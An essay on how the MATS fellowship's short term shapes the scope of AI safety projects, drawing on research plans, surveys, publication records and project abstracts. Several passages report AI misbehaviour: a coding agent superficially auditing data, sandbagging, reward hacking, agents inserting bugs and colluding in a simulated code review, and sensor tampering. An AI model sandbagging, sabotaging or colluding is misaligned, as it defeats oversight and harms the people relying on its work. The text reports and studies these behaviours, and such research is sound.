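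A fellow with a large question could do well under this rubric by dividing it up. The plan covered work after the program, so she could keep the full question in the document and promise only the first part for the term. Graders could also count the extension, where appropriate, when judging whether a project was achievable. The rubric also covered how the timeline would change if the planned work failed, which gave fellows a reason to choose a stopping date and a fallback.

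But none of the marks depended on whether the project still addressed the fellow's original question. She could fix this herself by adding two sentences, one stating that question and one explaining what the project will leave unanswered.

MATS promised feedback on the plans by the end of the summer program, which could be too late to change the main experiments. The plan therefore helped fellows most while they were writing it, or if their mentor read it promptly. MATS encouraged fellows to share drafts and said their work could later deviate somewhat from the plan.

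In winter 2023–24, all 63 MATS fellows had to submit a plan, and ten alumni graded the plans. The median grade was 76 out of 100. MATS changed its grading criteria before summer 2024, so the points may have been divided differently that winter.

High grades correlate weakly, if at all, with other measures of success. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's data, compared the grades with mentors' later ratings of their fellows using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.23 for 72 fellows in winter 2024–25, 0.11 for 98 in summer 2025 and 0.06 for 86 in winter 2026. Correlations with publications were between −0.04 and 0.08 in all three cohorts, though the winter 2026 fellows had finished their main term only about six weeks before the analysis was published.

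These numbers don't show that the graders were wrong. According to *MATS fellow selection*, mentors' ratings on separate qualities mostly move together, as if each mentor had one overall impression of the fellow. A mentor impressed by fast, careful work may give high ratings on every quality, even if the project has a weak theory of change. A grader who focuses on how the project reduces risk could reasonably disagree. The analysis recommended keeping the plan as a "forcing function" to make fellows think the project through, and relying on mentors to judge how well fellows did.

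MATS now calls the document the Fellow Research Plan, and in winter 2026 several teams gave symposium talks based on theirs. The plan can also affect whether a fellow continues into the extension. In summer 2024, that decision rested mainly on the mentor's assessment. By January 2026, according to MATS, it rested on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. The reviewers can't know how far a project has moved from its original question unless the fellow tells them.

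### How research managers help

Research managers help fellows narrow their question and then plan the research. For winter 2024–25, MATS described part of the managers' job as helping to "scope out and structure research direction". They also give feedback on research plans and help when a project stalls. In winter 2023–24, they ran a workshop and office hours on the research plan as well. One fellow from that cohort said their manager had encouraged them to think about the theory of change and the reasons for their research direction. Another, who was already an experienced researcher, found the manager's ideas for the plan valuable but didn't think the meetings were otherwise a great use of time.

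A research manager is well placed to notice when a project's question changes, because she hears about the project every week and isn't absorbed in the experiments. She doesn't need to be an expert in the subject to ask which result would change the fellow's mind, but it is harder for her to judge whether a questionnaire is a fair stand-in for real behavior. Among mentors who worked with a research manager in winter 2023–24, 40 percent suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

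### Coding agents and computing power

AI coding agents, which write and run code from plain instructions, make some projects quicker to build. MATS now generally expects Empirical track applicants to have a solid understanding of Python, both with and without AI coding tools. Kane, who used Anthropic's Claude Code for all his programming in winter 2026, gives the most detailed account of what these agents change within a term. The account is one fellow's view, MATS doesn't endorse it, and Kane warned that the details would go out of date very quickly.

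Kane found Claude Code very fast at writing working code, plots and small tools for reading his data. He settled on having it work on two experiments at once, with an occasional third or fourth agent for minor analysis. When he tried four full experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep enough of the details in his head to supervise them.

It was also poor at checking data. When Kane asked it to audit a dataset, it sometimes searched for likely words without reading the responses. When he asked for a blind comparison, in which the reviewer shouldn't know what behavior to look for, it often put the name of the behavior in the file name. When he needed a judgment on each of 150 responses, it often looked at fewer than 10 percent of them.

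More computing power shortens the wait for results. Kane at first ran experiments overnight, then realized that 32 processors could finish in half an hour what took two processors eight hours. The total processor time is the same, but a fellow can run several rounds of experiments in a day. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing a week for each fellow in Kane's cohort, and he and his teammate asked for $3,000 more. Kane says MATS then doubled the weekly amount for summer 2026 to encourage more ambitious projects. The limit for technical projects in winter 2027 works out at about $3,700 a week.

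If Kane's experience is typical, fellows can now build more in a term but can't check much more. The fellow studying whether agents report their failures might have all four sets of tasks ready in the time she had set aside for one. Testing two models on all four sets would bring her back to 800 records and 67 hours of reading. She could have another model read the records, but she would have to check a good share of its labels herself before trusting the rest.

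## Why a short term can favor small, clean problems

Faster coding lets a fellow attempt more in ten weeks, but the deadline can still favor small problems over large ones in three ways. Fellows may choose projects they expect to finish, judges may reward results they can see at the end of the term, and people with visible results may stay in the field while others leave. Each can happen without the other two, even when everyone involved is hardworking and honest.

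### What a fellow can expect to finish

Suppose the fellow studying deception sees from the start that she could do either of two projects. The small one is her lie detector. The large one addresses her original question, whether a model would deceive its overseers without being told to. She expects the small project to take about six weeks, from her first day to a finished poster, and the large one about 16. These are medians, so she thinks each project is as likely to take longer as it is to take less time.

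Research projects more often run far over than finish very early. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is lopsided in the same way. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of small projects take 3.6 to 9.9 weeks, and the same share of large ones take 9.7 to 26.4 weeks. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Her chance of finishing within ten weeks is then

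Φ(ln(10 ÷ median) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its center. For the lie detector, the number in the outer brackets is about 1.02, and her chance of finishing is 0.85. For the large project it is −0.94, and her chance is only 0.17.

If an unfinished project is worth nothing, she should multiply each project's value by her chance of finishing it. The large project is then the better choice only if it is worth at least 4.9 times as much as the lie detector.

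Only part of that gap comes from the deadline. The large project takes 2.7 times as long, so a researcher with a permanent job would also want it to be worth at least 2.7 times as much. The ten-week limit raises that minimum to 4.9 times. A project worth three or four times as much as the lie detector would therefore be worth doing in a permanent job but not in a fellowship. A fellow who turns it down for this reason is sensibly leaving the larger question for later.

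The bar also depends on how predictable the large project is. If its standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.5, with the same median, it would be more likely to go unusually fast, so her chance of finishing would rise to 0.32 and the bar would fall to about 2.7. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a newcomer will never solve some hard problems, however long she has.

### When unfinished work counts

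Unfinished work is usually worth something. If the fellow runs out of time, other researchers can still use whatever test situations she has built. Suppose that an unfinished project, large or small, keeps a fraction *f* of the value it would have had if she had finished. The large project must then be worth at least

(0.85 + 0.15*f*) ÷ (0.17 + 0.83*f*)

times as much as the small one. The table gives the result for several values of *f*, calculated from the unrounded chances.

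| Value an unfinished project keeps | How many times as valuable the large project must be |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 |
| 10 percent | 3.4 |
| 20 percent | 2.6 |
| 50 percent | 1.6 |

When unfinished projects keep about 19 percent of their value, the bar returns to 2.7, its level without a deadline. This calculation slightly overstates the case for the large project, because it leaves out the four weeks that a fellow who finishes the lie detector in week six could spend on something else. Still, a fairly small amount of credit for partial work removes most of the pressure toward small projects. Planning a useful fallback, as Garrett and colleagues advise, is one way to get that credit.

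People value the same unfinished work differently. Say the large project is worth three times as much as the lie detector, and other researchers could use a fifth of either project if she didn't finish it. Attempting the large project would then be better for the field, with an expected value of 1.02 against 0.88 for the lie detector. But if the people deciding on her next grant give no credit for unfinished work, the expected benefit to her career is 0.52 for the large project and 0.85 for the small one. She would be right to choose the small project for her career, though the field would lose a little.

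### What judges can see

Judges have good reasons to give unfinished work less credit. They can't easily tell a fellow who made a brave attempt at a hard problem from one who wasted the term, and they rarely have long to find out. At the winter 2023–24 symposium, audience members graded each ten-minute talk out of 100, with 50 points for "what", 30 for "why" and 20 for style. The average talk got 15 evaluations, and one got only four. The average score was 86, so the audience wasn't grading many people harshly. But a fellow needs only one slide to explain a detector that is right 93 percent of the time, and much longer to explain why six weeks of inconclusive experiments were worthwhile.

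Employers can also have trouble recognizing strong applicants. In an online discussion of AI safety careers, an experienced hiring manager said their team would plausibly have passed over two or three of four people it had hired if whoever read the résumés hadn't realized what made them stand out. The manager also thought that MATS fellows have an advantage because employers know what doing well at MATS looks like. A published paper probably helps applicants the employer doesn't know in much the same way.

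A mentor who has watched the work for weeks can credit a good attempt more easily than an audience or a recruiter can. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows halfway through the term on research taste and theory of change as well as technical skill, so at least some of the judging didn't depend on final results. But MATS noted in its retrospective that fellows can be reluctant to reveal their problems to mentors, because mentors also evaluate them for later stages of the program. A fellow with a large project has more problems to hide, and if she hides them until week eight, her mentor has little time to help her save a useful part of the project.

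Researchers without a ten-week deadline can also choose projects partly by whether they will have something to show at the end. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how AI safety research grew apart from academia, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

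### Who stays in the field

Small projects can come to dominate even if fellows have no preference for them. If 100 fellows choose by coin toss and 50 end up with each project, then on the odds above, about 42 finish the small project and about nine finish the large one. If only people with finished results get another year of research, those who did small projects make up more than four-fifths of those who remain. If half of the people without finished results also stay, the share is about three-fifths. The same selection can happen again at each new grant or job application.

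Whether people stay depends partly on money. At the end of the winter 2023–24 term, funding was the second most common career obstacle fellows named, and more of them named it than at the start. MATS wasn't surprised, since fellows had just received a grant when they took the first survey. MATS also thought fewer mentors might have hired their fellows straight after the program than in the previous cohort.

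John Wentworth, who mentored Garrett and colleagues, thinks this kind of selection has shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he argued that most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", a reference to the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He illustrated the idea with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob. Both have just finished computer science degrees and join MATS or a similar program, or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is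 getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some toy results, feels he is making progress and carries on. In other versions, Alice keeps trying until she burns out, or funders correctly see that she has no results and stop paying her.

Nobody in this story does anything wrong. Alice is honest about her lack of progress, Bob is encouraged by real results, and the funders use the best evidence they have. The argument has four premises:

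1. The problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI are so hard that most newcomers get nowhere on them in a few months.
2. Newcomers can get tangible results on easier problems in the same time.
3. It is very hard to measure how much a piece of research reduces the risk, but easy to see whether it is making progress on something.
4. Researchers and funders rely on visible progress when they decide who carries on.

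If all four premises are true, most of the field ends up working on easy problems. Wentworth acknowledges that these could still be the right problems to work on. To call the outcome a failure, he needs a fifth premise, that solving the easy problems wouldn't remove any of the main obstacles to making AI safe. He mostly assumes this and points readers to other posts for the arguments. The second and third premises are hard to dispute, and the fourth is at least plausible. Most of the disagreement is about the first and fifth.

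Wentworth applies the same model to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of the risks rules out racing, and another's can be stretched to allow it, so the company adopts the second view. This matters for fellowships, though it has little to do with term length, because many mentors work at AI companies. Their employers' preference for certain problems could shape their streams before any fellow applies.

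Wentworth's argument has limited bearing on ten-week terms. Alice spends "a few months" on her problem, but he blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, part of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, rather than the length of her program. In his view, the students these clubs bring in mostly lack the technical knowledge to see where to start on the hardest problems. He puts the necessary level at roughly that of a postdoctoral physicist. He has tried training people and now doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. If he is right, Alice would probably still have been stuck after a year, and a longer fellowship would mainly help people who already have the background.

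### Turning away from a hard problem

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees individual newcomers drift toward easy problems. He describes a third researcher, Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which in extreme cases would make its failures undetectable. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier.

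On this account, Carol justifies her choice only afterward. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and claim that it is impossible otherwise. She may say that an easier version will still help a little, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in a single attempt. Apparently, they very reliably added a simplifying assumption and claimed that the level was impossible without it.

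Alice knowingly gives up on her problem after months of work. Carol's case is one of problem substitution, in which she switches to an easier version when she has hardly started and may never notice the switch. This could happen on the first day of a ten-week term or a five-year job. A deadline gives her one more excuse to switch, and a good one, since the harder version might really not fit in the time.

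One commenter doubted that people flinch like this, because researchers can win respect by pointing out a new difficulty. Wentworth's description is also very hard to test. A fellow who has carefully narrowed her question would, like one who is flinching, say that she isn't solving the full problem and hopes an easier version will help. Wentworth thinks that someone who is flinching will replace each excuse with another, so you can't tell from a fellow's reasons which kind she is. Sherburn's question about whether any possible result would change her mind is more useful here, because a fellow who has narrowed her question well can describe such a result and Carol probably can't.

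### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters defended the easier problems. One compared the dispute to the history of language models. Some older researchers had insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and that improving them wasn't progress toward real understanding. The commenter thought even skeptics now had to admit that the networks were a major advance. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with size when it came out. It was hard at the time to tell a first step from a dead end, and the commenter thought interpretability was in a similar position.

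Wentworth agreed that progress on a hard problem doesn't have to look like a direct attack on it, and that a field can advance even if most of its work is poor. But he objected that the poor work in alignment is also the most popular. He suggested asking whether research would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem. He also said that interpretability didn't fit his criticism well, and that it could plausibly deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. That concession matters a lot for MATS, where interpretability featured in more than half of the talks in winter 2023–24.

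Other commenters questioned the example. One thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's problem and Bob's debate work were both hopeless, and said that people often give up on trial and error at the first apparent hurdle. An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called research on debate vitally important. If these commenters are right, Bob is working on a serious problem and Alice may have left hers too early. With a few more months she might have found a way past the obstacle, so term length would matter more than it does in Wentworth's account.

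The need for feedback is probably the best reason to start with a small project. One commenter pointed out that theoretical work often gives no reliable sign that it will lead to anything useful, and that people reason badly through long abstract arguments when they don't check them against reality. Garrett and colleagues learned this from the two projects they dropped in Wentworth's stream. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses proxy tasks to get feedback while keeping the larger problem in view, and Transformer reported that the team was pulling back from some of its work on models' internal mechanisms.

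Beginners also need to finish projects to learn. A fellow who completes a small project has to decide when the evidence is good enough, write it up and hear other people's criticisms. If her project is still half built in week ten, she has practiced mostly the early stages of research. This is a good argument for a small first project, but it doesn't hold for fellows who have already finished several. One mentor from winter 2023–24 took a different view, saying that becoming a good researcher depends partly on putting in the hours, including on projects that fail. Both views can be right if the failed projects get far enough for the fellow to learn why they failed.

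One commenter thought that work on the hardest questions requires a willingness to stay confused, and noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another replied that this is a serious problem for funders, who can't easily decide whom to support if good work is unrecognizable for years. A physics PhD student wrote that they would happily do low-paid work for someone with large theoretical ambitions while they learned the subject. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, where they worried they would end up streetlighting, or working on tractable problems instead of important ones. This student is close to the kind of person Wentworth wants to recruit, so programs could lose some of these people before the term starts.

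Transformer also found that AI safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters, but attributed this to a close-knit community that values speed and familiarity. Many of its members share funders, offices and friends. The article reported a roughly twentyfold increase in applications to MATS over three years, but did not discuss the length of fellowships. It also noted that AI experiments are quick, whereas publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take a six-year PhD. By that standard, ten weeks is less restrictive in AI safety than it would be in many sciences.

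### What MATS's survey adds

MATS's winter 2023–24 survey is a modest test of these ideas. At the start and end of the term, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Publication record was the most common answer, and over 60 percent of fellows still named it at the end, which is at least 34 people if all 56 who completed the final survey answered this question.

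The number of winter fellows who named publication record had fallen since the start of the term, whereas in summer 2023 it had risen. MATS's staff thought the change suggested that the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish, and this matched the staff's informal impressions.

We would expect this if fellows choose projects partly for how the work will look to judges. Most fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle, and staff believed they had acted on that concern. The survey provides little evidence about who stays in the field, because fellows answered it before leaving the program.

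The survey falls well short of proving this, mainly because MATS asked about careers, not project size. A publishable project can be ambitious, and a fellow can change direction repeatedly while working only on small projects. The survey also doesn't show what fellows would have worked on with more time.

The comparison between the two cohorts is also weak. The winter cohort had different fellows, and 16 of its 23 mentors were new to the program. Its main term was ten weeks instead of eight, so some fellows may have felt better about their publication record because they had more time to finish a paper. In that case the survey would be evidence that longer terms help people finish, but it would not be evidence about whether they had chosen smaller questions. Chance could also have contributed. MATS said that random differences in which fellows it selected could easily explain a similar change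 in how many named software engineering as an obstacle.

Fellows also rated their research taste 1.35 points higher out of 10 at the end of the term than at the start. If they did focus more on publishable work, they still seem to have felt that their judgment improved. Self-ratings are a poor measure of judgment, though, and a fellow who has just finished a clean project may feel especially confident in hers.

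Far fewer mentors reported that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than was possible in ten weeks. This is the staff's interpretation of answers from at most 23 people, but it suggests that experienced researchers also overestimate how much of a large question they can answer in one term.

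## What the retrospectives show about outputs

MATS has published detailed retrospectives of two main terms, summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. Both came out within months of the term, while many fellows were continuing their projects in the extension, so they consist mostly of ratings and forecasts. Later alumni surveys and publication records count papers, but they mix main-term projects with the fellows' later work. MATS doesn't appear to have published a full retrospective of any cohort from 2025 or 2026.

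### Ratings from summer 2023

After MATS released its summer 2023 retrospective late that year, a reader asked which research outputs it thought most valuable. MATS answered that it's hard to judge a fellow's research or career until 3 to 12 months after the program, and that it would report on this separately. MATS also remarked that mentors seemed especially valuable to fellows who published during the program, so at least some of the 60 did. But most of the evidence on the quality of the work comes from ratings.

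MATS asked mentors, the best-informed judges, how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, on a scale where 5 meant they were on the fence and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. MATS reported that the average was 8.1 and that 94 percent of fellows got a 7 or higher. One reader pointed out that people usually treat a 7 or 8 on such scales as neutral, so the result might mean that 6 percent of fellows had failed. MATS replied that 28 percent had received a 9 and 18 percent a 10. A mentor added that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and saved higher marks for obvious cases. Not every mentor answered, and each had their own standards, but those who did seem to have been very keen on nearly half of the projects they rated.

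A mentor can be keen for a project to continue without being satisfied with what it has produced. A fellow who found a promising method in week eight but had no results yet might well deserve a 10.

The grades for research plans give a rough idea of where fellows were weakest. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the research they planned to do. At the end of the term, they rated their improvement in developing a theory of change at 5.9 out of 10, against 7.2 for technical skills. This may be because fellows learn to run experiments faster than they learn to connect them to a risk. However, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and some mentors told them to focus on their research instead. The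 weakness had mostly gone by winter 2023–24, when the median plan got 15 of 20 points for its threat model and 32 of 40 for each of the other two parts.

About a third of the fellows' final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. One commenter thought this partly confirmed a worry that projects with quick feedback and legible results were crowding out speculative ones, and guessed that half those shares, or less, would be better. MATS disagreed, saying that projects that frequently "touch reality" often offer the most value and that it had also supported several neglected agendas. It added that its funders' preferences had some influence on which mentors it chose, and that it had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor. Mentor availability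 and funders' preferences may therefore have shaped the mix of projects as much as the eight-week limit did.

### What mentors forecast, and what they got

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 term, MATS asked mentors which career outcomes they thought each fellow could achieve "in the next year if they wanted to". The mentors answered for 56 of the 63 fellows. Of these, they thought 43 could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company, and nine could found a new AI safety research organization.

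The first of those figures, 77 percent, is a forecast rather than a result. Mentors judged the fellows' ability about five weeks into the program, and the fellows had another year to write the paper. The figure probably reflects whom MATS had selected more than what ten weeks of research can produce.

Mentors' enthusiasm ratings averaged 8.1 in both summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, but MATS had changed the question. It first asked whether the research should continue, and then whether the fellow should get further support. A mentor could think highly of a fellow and poorly of the project, so the identical averages don't show that the projects were equally good.

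Mentors were less happy about progress on their own research. Of the benefits MATS asked about, advancing their own agenda fell furthest short of what mentors expected. MATS suggested that the high hopes of first-time mentors may explain much of this, but it didn't report how many mentors were disappointed.

When MATS asked mentors about the biggest impact of their mentoring, some named research. One said a project on benchmarking interpretability methods was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. Another expected at least one high-impact paper at a top conference. A returning mentor mentioned work from a cohort a year earlier on steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. One mentor thought the research output had mattered less than the experience of mentoring, though partly for unusual reasons, and expected to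 take on more interns that summer as a result.

Mentors can be both optimistic about their fellows and disappointed about their agendas. The mentor of the hypothetical fellow with the lie detector could reasonably expect her to have a conference paper within a year and still be no closer to knowing whether models deceive their overseers. Some of the disappointed mentors may also have judged too early, since a useful result can take more than ten weeks.

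### Two surveys of alumni

In September 2024, MATS published an analysis of how alumni were doing after its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It covers the 72 alumni, 46 percent of the total, who answered a survey in early to mid 2024.

About 49 respondents (68 percent) had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field discusses its work. LessWrong posts don't go through peer review, so "published" here could mean anything from a blog post to a conference paper.

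More than half of the roughly 157 alumni didn't answer the survey. The true publication rate would be 31 percent if none of those who didn't answer had published anything, and 85 percent if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true rate may well have been somewhat below 68 percent, because people with something to report are probably more willing to fill in a form about their careers.

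MATS also asked what difference the program had made, and 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This is weak evidence of the program's effect, because respondents could accurately answer "possibly" even if they thought the chance was small. Ten percent thought MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Only 8 percent said it had made the publication much better.

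In the comments, one PhD student described trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, and another respondent said that a workshop paper written during the program had led directly to a job. A third had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, especially those that connected with other people's work. This respondent didn't want to write up a result that got some upvotes and was then forgotten. Respondents also had complaints, including that the research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

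MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's data covers 106 of these, from people whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later. Its cohort figures add up to about 68 people (64 percent) with at least one publication since MATS and about 35 (33 percent) with a paper at a top-tier conference. The analysis treats these results as an upper bound, since engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

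Respondents could also say how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, named by 32 people, while 30 named a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Résumés and references mainly help other people judge the fellow, so many alumni evidently valued the program partly for what it let them show employers.

### Counting the papers

*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, uses a record of alumni publications, so its figures don't depend on who answers a survey. The table below combines its figures for fellows who stopped after the main term and those who continued into the extension. Anyone who took part in several cohorts counts only in the latest one.

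| Cohort | People tracked | With at least one publication | Time from end of main term to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 (65 percent) | 26 months |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76 percent) | About 20 months |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 (77 percent) | About 14 months |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59 percent) | Under 9 months |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 (14 percent) | 6 weeks |

The winter 2026 figure is the closest measure of what fellows publish from the main term alone. Six weeks after a twelve-week term, about one in seven fellows had a publication, and some of these may have come from earlier work. Most projects evidently end the term as posters and become papers later, if at all. MATS described the same pattern in 2023, when it expected fellows to use the extension to turn their projects into "what are usually their first publications". After the spring 2024 extension,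 MATS reported that 75 percent of fellows had published results in some form, including code and forum posts.

Publishing is still common once fellows have had time for it. More than half of the summer 2025 fellows had at least one publication within nine months. The winter 2023–24 cohort had a lower rate than the two cohorts after it, even though its fellows had the longest time to publish. This may be because the cohorts differed, or because some winter fellows returned later and are now counted elsewhere.

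These records also allow a rough check on the mentors' forecast that 77 percent of the winter 2023–24 fellows they rated could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. More than two years later, only 65 percent of the people tracked had any publication, so 77 percent is clearly too high as an estimate of how many fellows published such a paper within a year. The mentors may still have been right, because they were judging what fellows could do if they wanted to, and some fellows will have taken jobs in which they don't publish.

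The 2025 alumni survey makes the same cohort look more productive than the publication record does. All ten members who answered reported a publication, and seven of them reported a top-tier conference paper. Part of the difference from 65 percent could come from alumni counting things that the publication record leaves out, such as forum posts. The rest is probably due to who chose to answer.

MATS also publishes totals for the whole program. In January 2026, it said that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and that its fellows had co-authored over 160 research papers with more than 7,800 citations. It gave an h-index of 40, meaning 40 of the papers had at least 40 citations each. MATS doesn't seem to have published newer totals for papers or citations, though it has gained many more alumni since.

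These numbers, which average roughly 49 citations per paper, are impressive for a program that was then about four years old. But they don't measure how much research fellows do in a main term. They include papers whether fellows wrote them during the ten weeks, in the extension, or with old collaborators a year later. "Co-authored" can also mean anything from doing most of the work to running one experiment.

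*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a summer 2023 fellow's paper, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. The award came the year after the eight-week main term. MATS credits the program with the paper, but the totals can't show how much of the work the fellow had done by the end of those eight weeks.

The AI Futures Model raises a further problem because MATS lists it among its fellows' research, but it wasn't anyone's summer project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) published the model, which forecasts when superhuman AI will arrive, in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, had been fellows that summer, with Eli Lifland as their mentor. Halstead's project was about how long the parties to an AI pause treaty could be confident that it would last. Kastner wrote a scenario in which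 the head of a leading AI company uses its systems to seize power. MATS can fairly claim some credit for bringing the authors together, but the model isn't an example of what fellows can finish in ten weeks.

### The summer 2025 projects

The summer 2025 project list is better evidence of what fellows have at the end of a term, because it came out before they had time to do much more. Michala, Filan and Kidd (2025) released it in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* on 9 September, 18 days after the symposium. The ten spotlight teams are a selected group, but MATS chose them based on their mid-term research plans, before it could see their final results.

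MATS (2025) printed a short abstract for each talk and poster. The ten spotlight teams had 15 fellows in total, and six of the talks had a single presenter. Four of the ten talks were about overseeing and controlling AI systems, two were about security, and the other four covered governance, interpretability, evaluations and the theory of agents. None of the talk abstracts includes a numerical result. This makes sense if the talks were based on plans, but it makes the abstracts more useful for studying scope than for judging success.

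Benjamin Arnav and Yulong Lin gave a talk called "Black box approaches for mitigating research sabotage". They studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Using only the model's outputs, they looked for subtle inconsistencies in its reasoning, confidence and behavior. Their poster had a narrower title, "Same Question, Different Lies: Black-Box Sandbagging Detection". According to its abstract, these inconsistencies "in some cases" distinguish sandbagging models from models that are simply incompetent.

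Comparing the two kinds of model was important because without it they could have spotted poor performance but not told whether it was deliberate. The talk's title still covers much more than their project did. A model could sabotage research by planting errors while performing well everywhere else, and spotting sabotage is only the first step in mitigating it. The poster's title is narrower and describes what they tested more accurately.

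Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper changed their plan partway through a project to build monitors, which are models that read what an AI agent does and flag signs of scheming. They first trained a monitor on examples of sabotage and tested whether it could detect reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) in a set of coding problems. This test is hard because the monitor has to recognize a kind of misbehavior that wasn't in its training data. They then switched to a monitor that is given only the agent's actions, trained it on synthetic data, and tested it on cases where they were extremely confident of the right label.

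The abstract doesn't include their reasons for switching, but unreliable labels are a good one. If the labels are often wrong, a high score means very little. But the cases people can label very confidently are probably also the easiest for a monitor. That left open how well it handles ambiguous cases, which someone using it on real agents would want to know.

In the poster session, Krishna Patel's project made particularly open use of a stand-in, with French taking the place of dual-use knowledge, which people can use for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Developers might control such knowledge by confining it to certain parts of a model during training and switching those parts on only for users they trust. Patel tested this by confining French to designated components of a mixture of experts, a type of network that uses only some of its many components for each input.

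French is a convenient stand-in because it is harmless and easy to recognize. But dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology much more than French overlaps with English, so success with French doesn't show that the method would work on dangerous biology. The abstract names the stand-in and says that realistic domains come next, which makes this a narrowed project rather than problem substitution. It would become problem substitution if the follow-up never happened and people still cited the result as a way to control dangerous knowledge.

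Other posters did report numbers. Jennifer Nzambi, Ares Panos and Roger Dearnaley simulated code review by AI agents who could earn bonuses by introducing bugs. The agents did so at rates ranging from 6.6 percent for GPT-5 to 62.9 percent for Gemini, and saboteurs sent their code to each other for review without being told to. Because the simulation rewarded bugs and included saboteurs by design, these rates don't show how often agents would introduce bugs in a real software project.

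Some projects were ambitious or had mixed results. Su Lee worked on the mathematical foundations of a theory of intelligent agency meant to apply at every scale. Adam Karvonen trained models to introspect, meaning to report on their own internal states, and found some evidence of this in a narrow setting but no sign that it generalized. These examples can't show how common such projects are, but they do show that fellows can take them on in a ten-week term.

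### What nobody has measured

MATS already collects applications, research plans and final presentations, which contain much of the information needed to find out how often fellows end up with a smaller problem than they intended. An independent reader could compare each fellow's documents and judge whether the final result helps answer the question in the application. The reader could also record whether the fellow said what was missing, to distinguish deliberate narrowing from drift. MATS hasn't published an analysis like this.

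Lists of final posters also leave out abandoned projects. Garrett and colleagues would have appeared with only their third project, not the two they dropped. If fellows in one cohort each tried three hard problems before settling on an easy one, and fellows in another chose the easy one on the first day, the two lists could look identical. MATS had the impression that the winter 2023–24 fellows changed direction less often, but that can't replace a count of how often they did.

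Mentors' ratings don't fill these gaps. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, says that mentors in later cohorts rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Neither these ratings nor the earlier ones from winter 2023–24 cover whether the project still addresses the original question. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, from the same analysis, says that quality can't be observed directly and that the available measures changed between cohorts.

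MATS mentors' average ratings were also steady, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, although the last term was two weeks longer. The extra time may have made no difference to the quality of fellows' work, but it is equally possible that mentors expected more from a longer term and marked more strictly.

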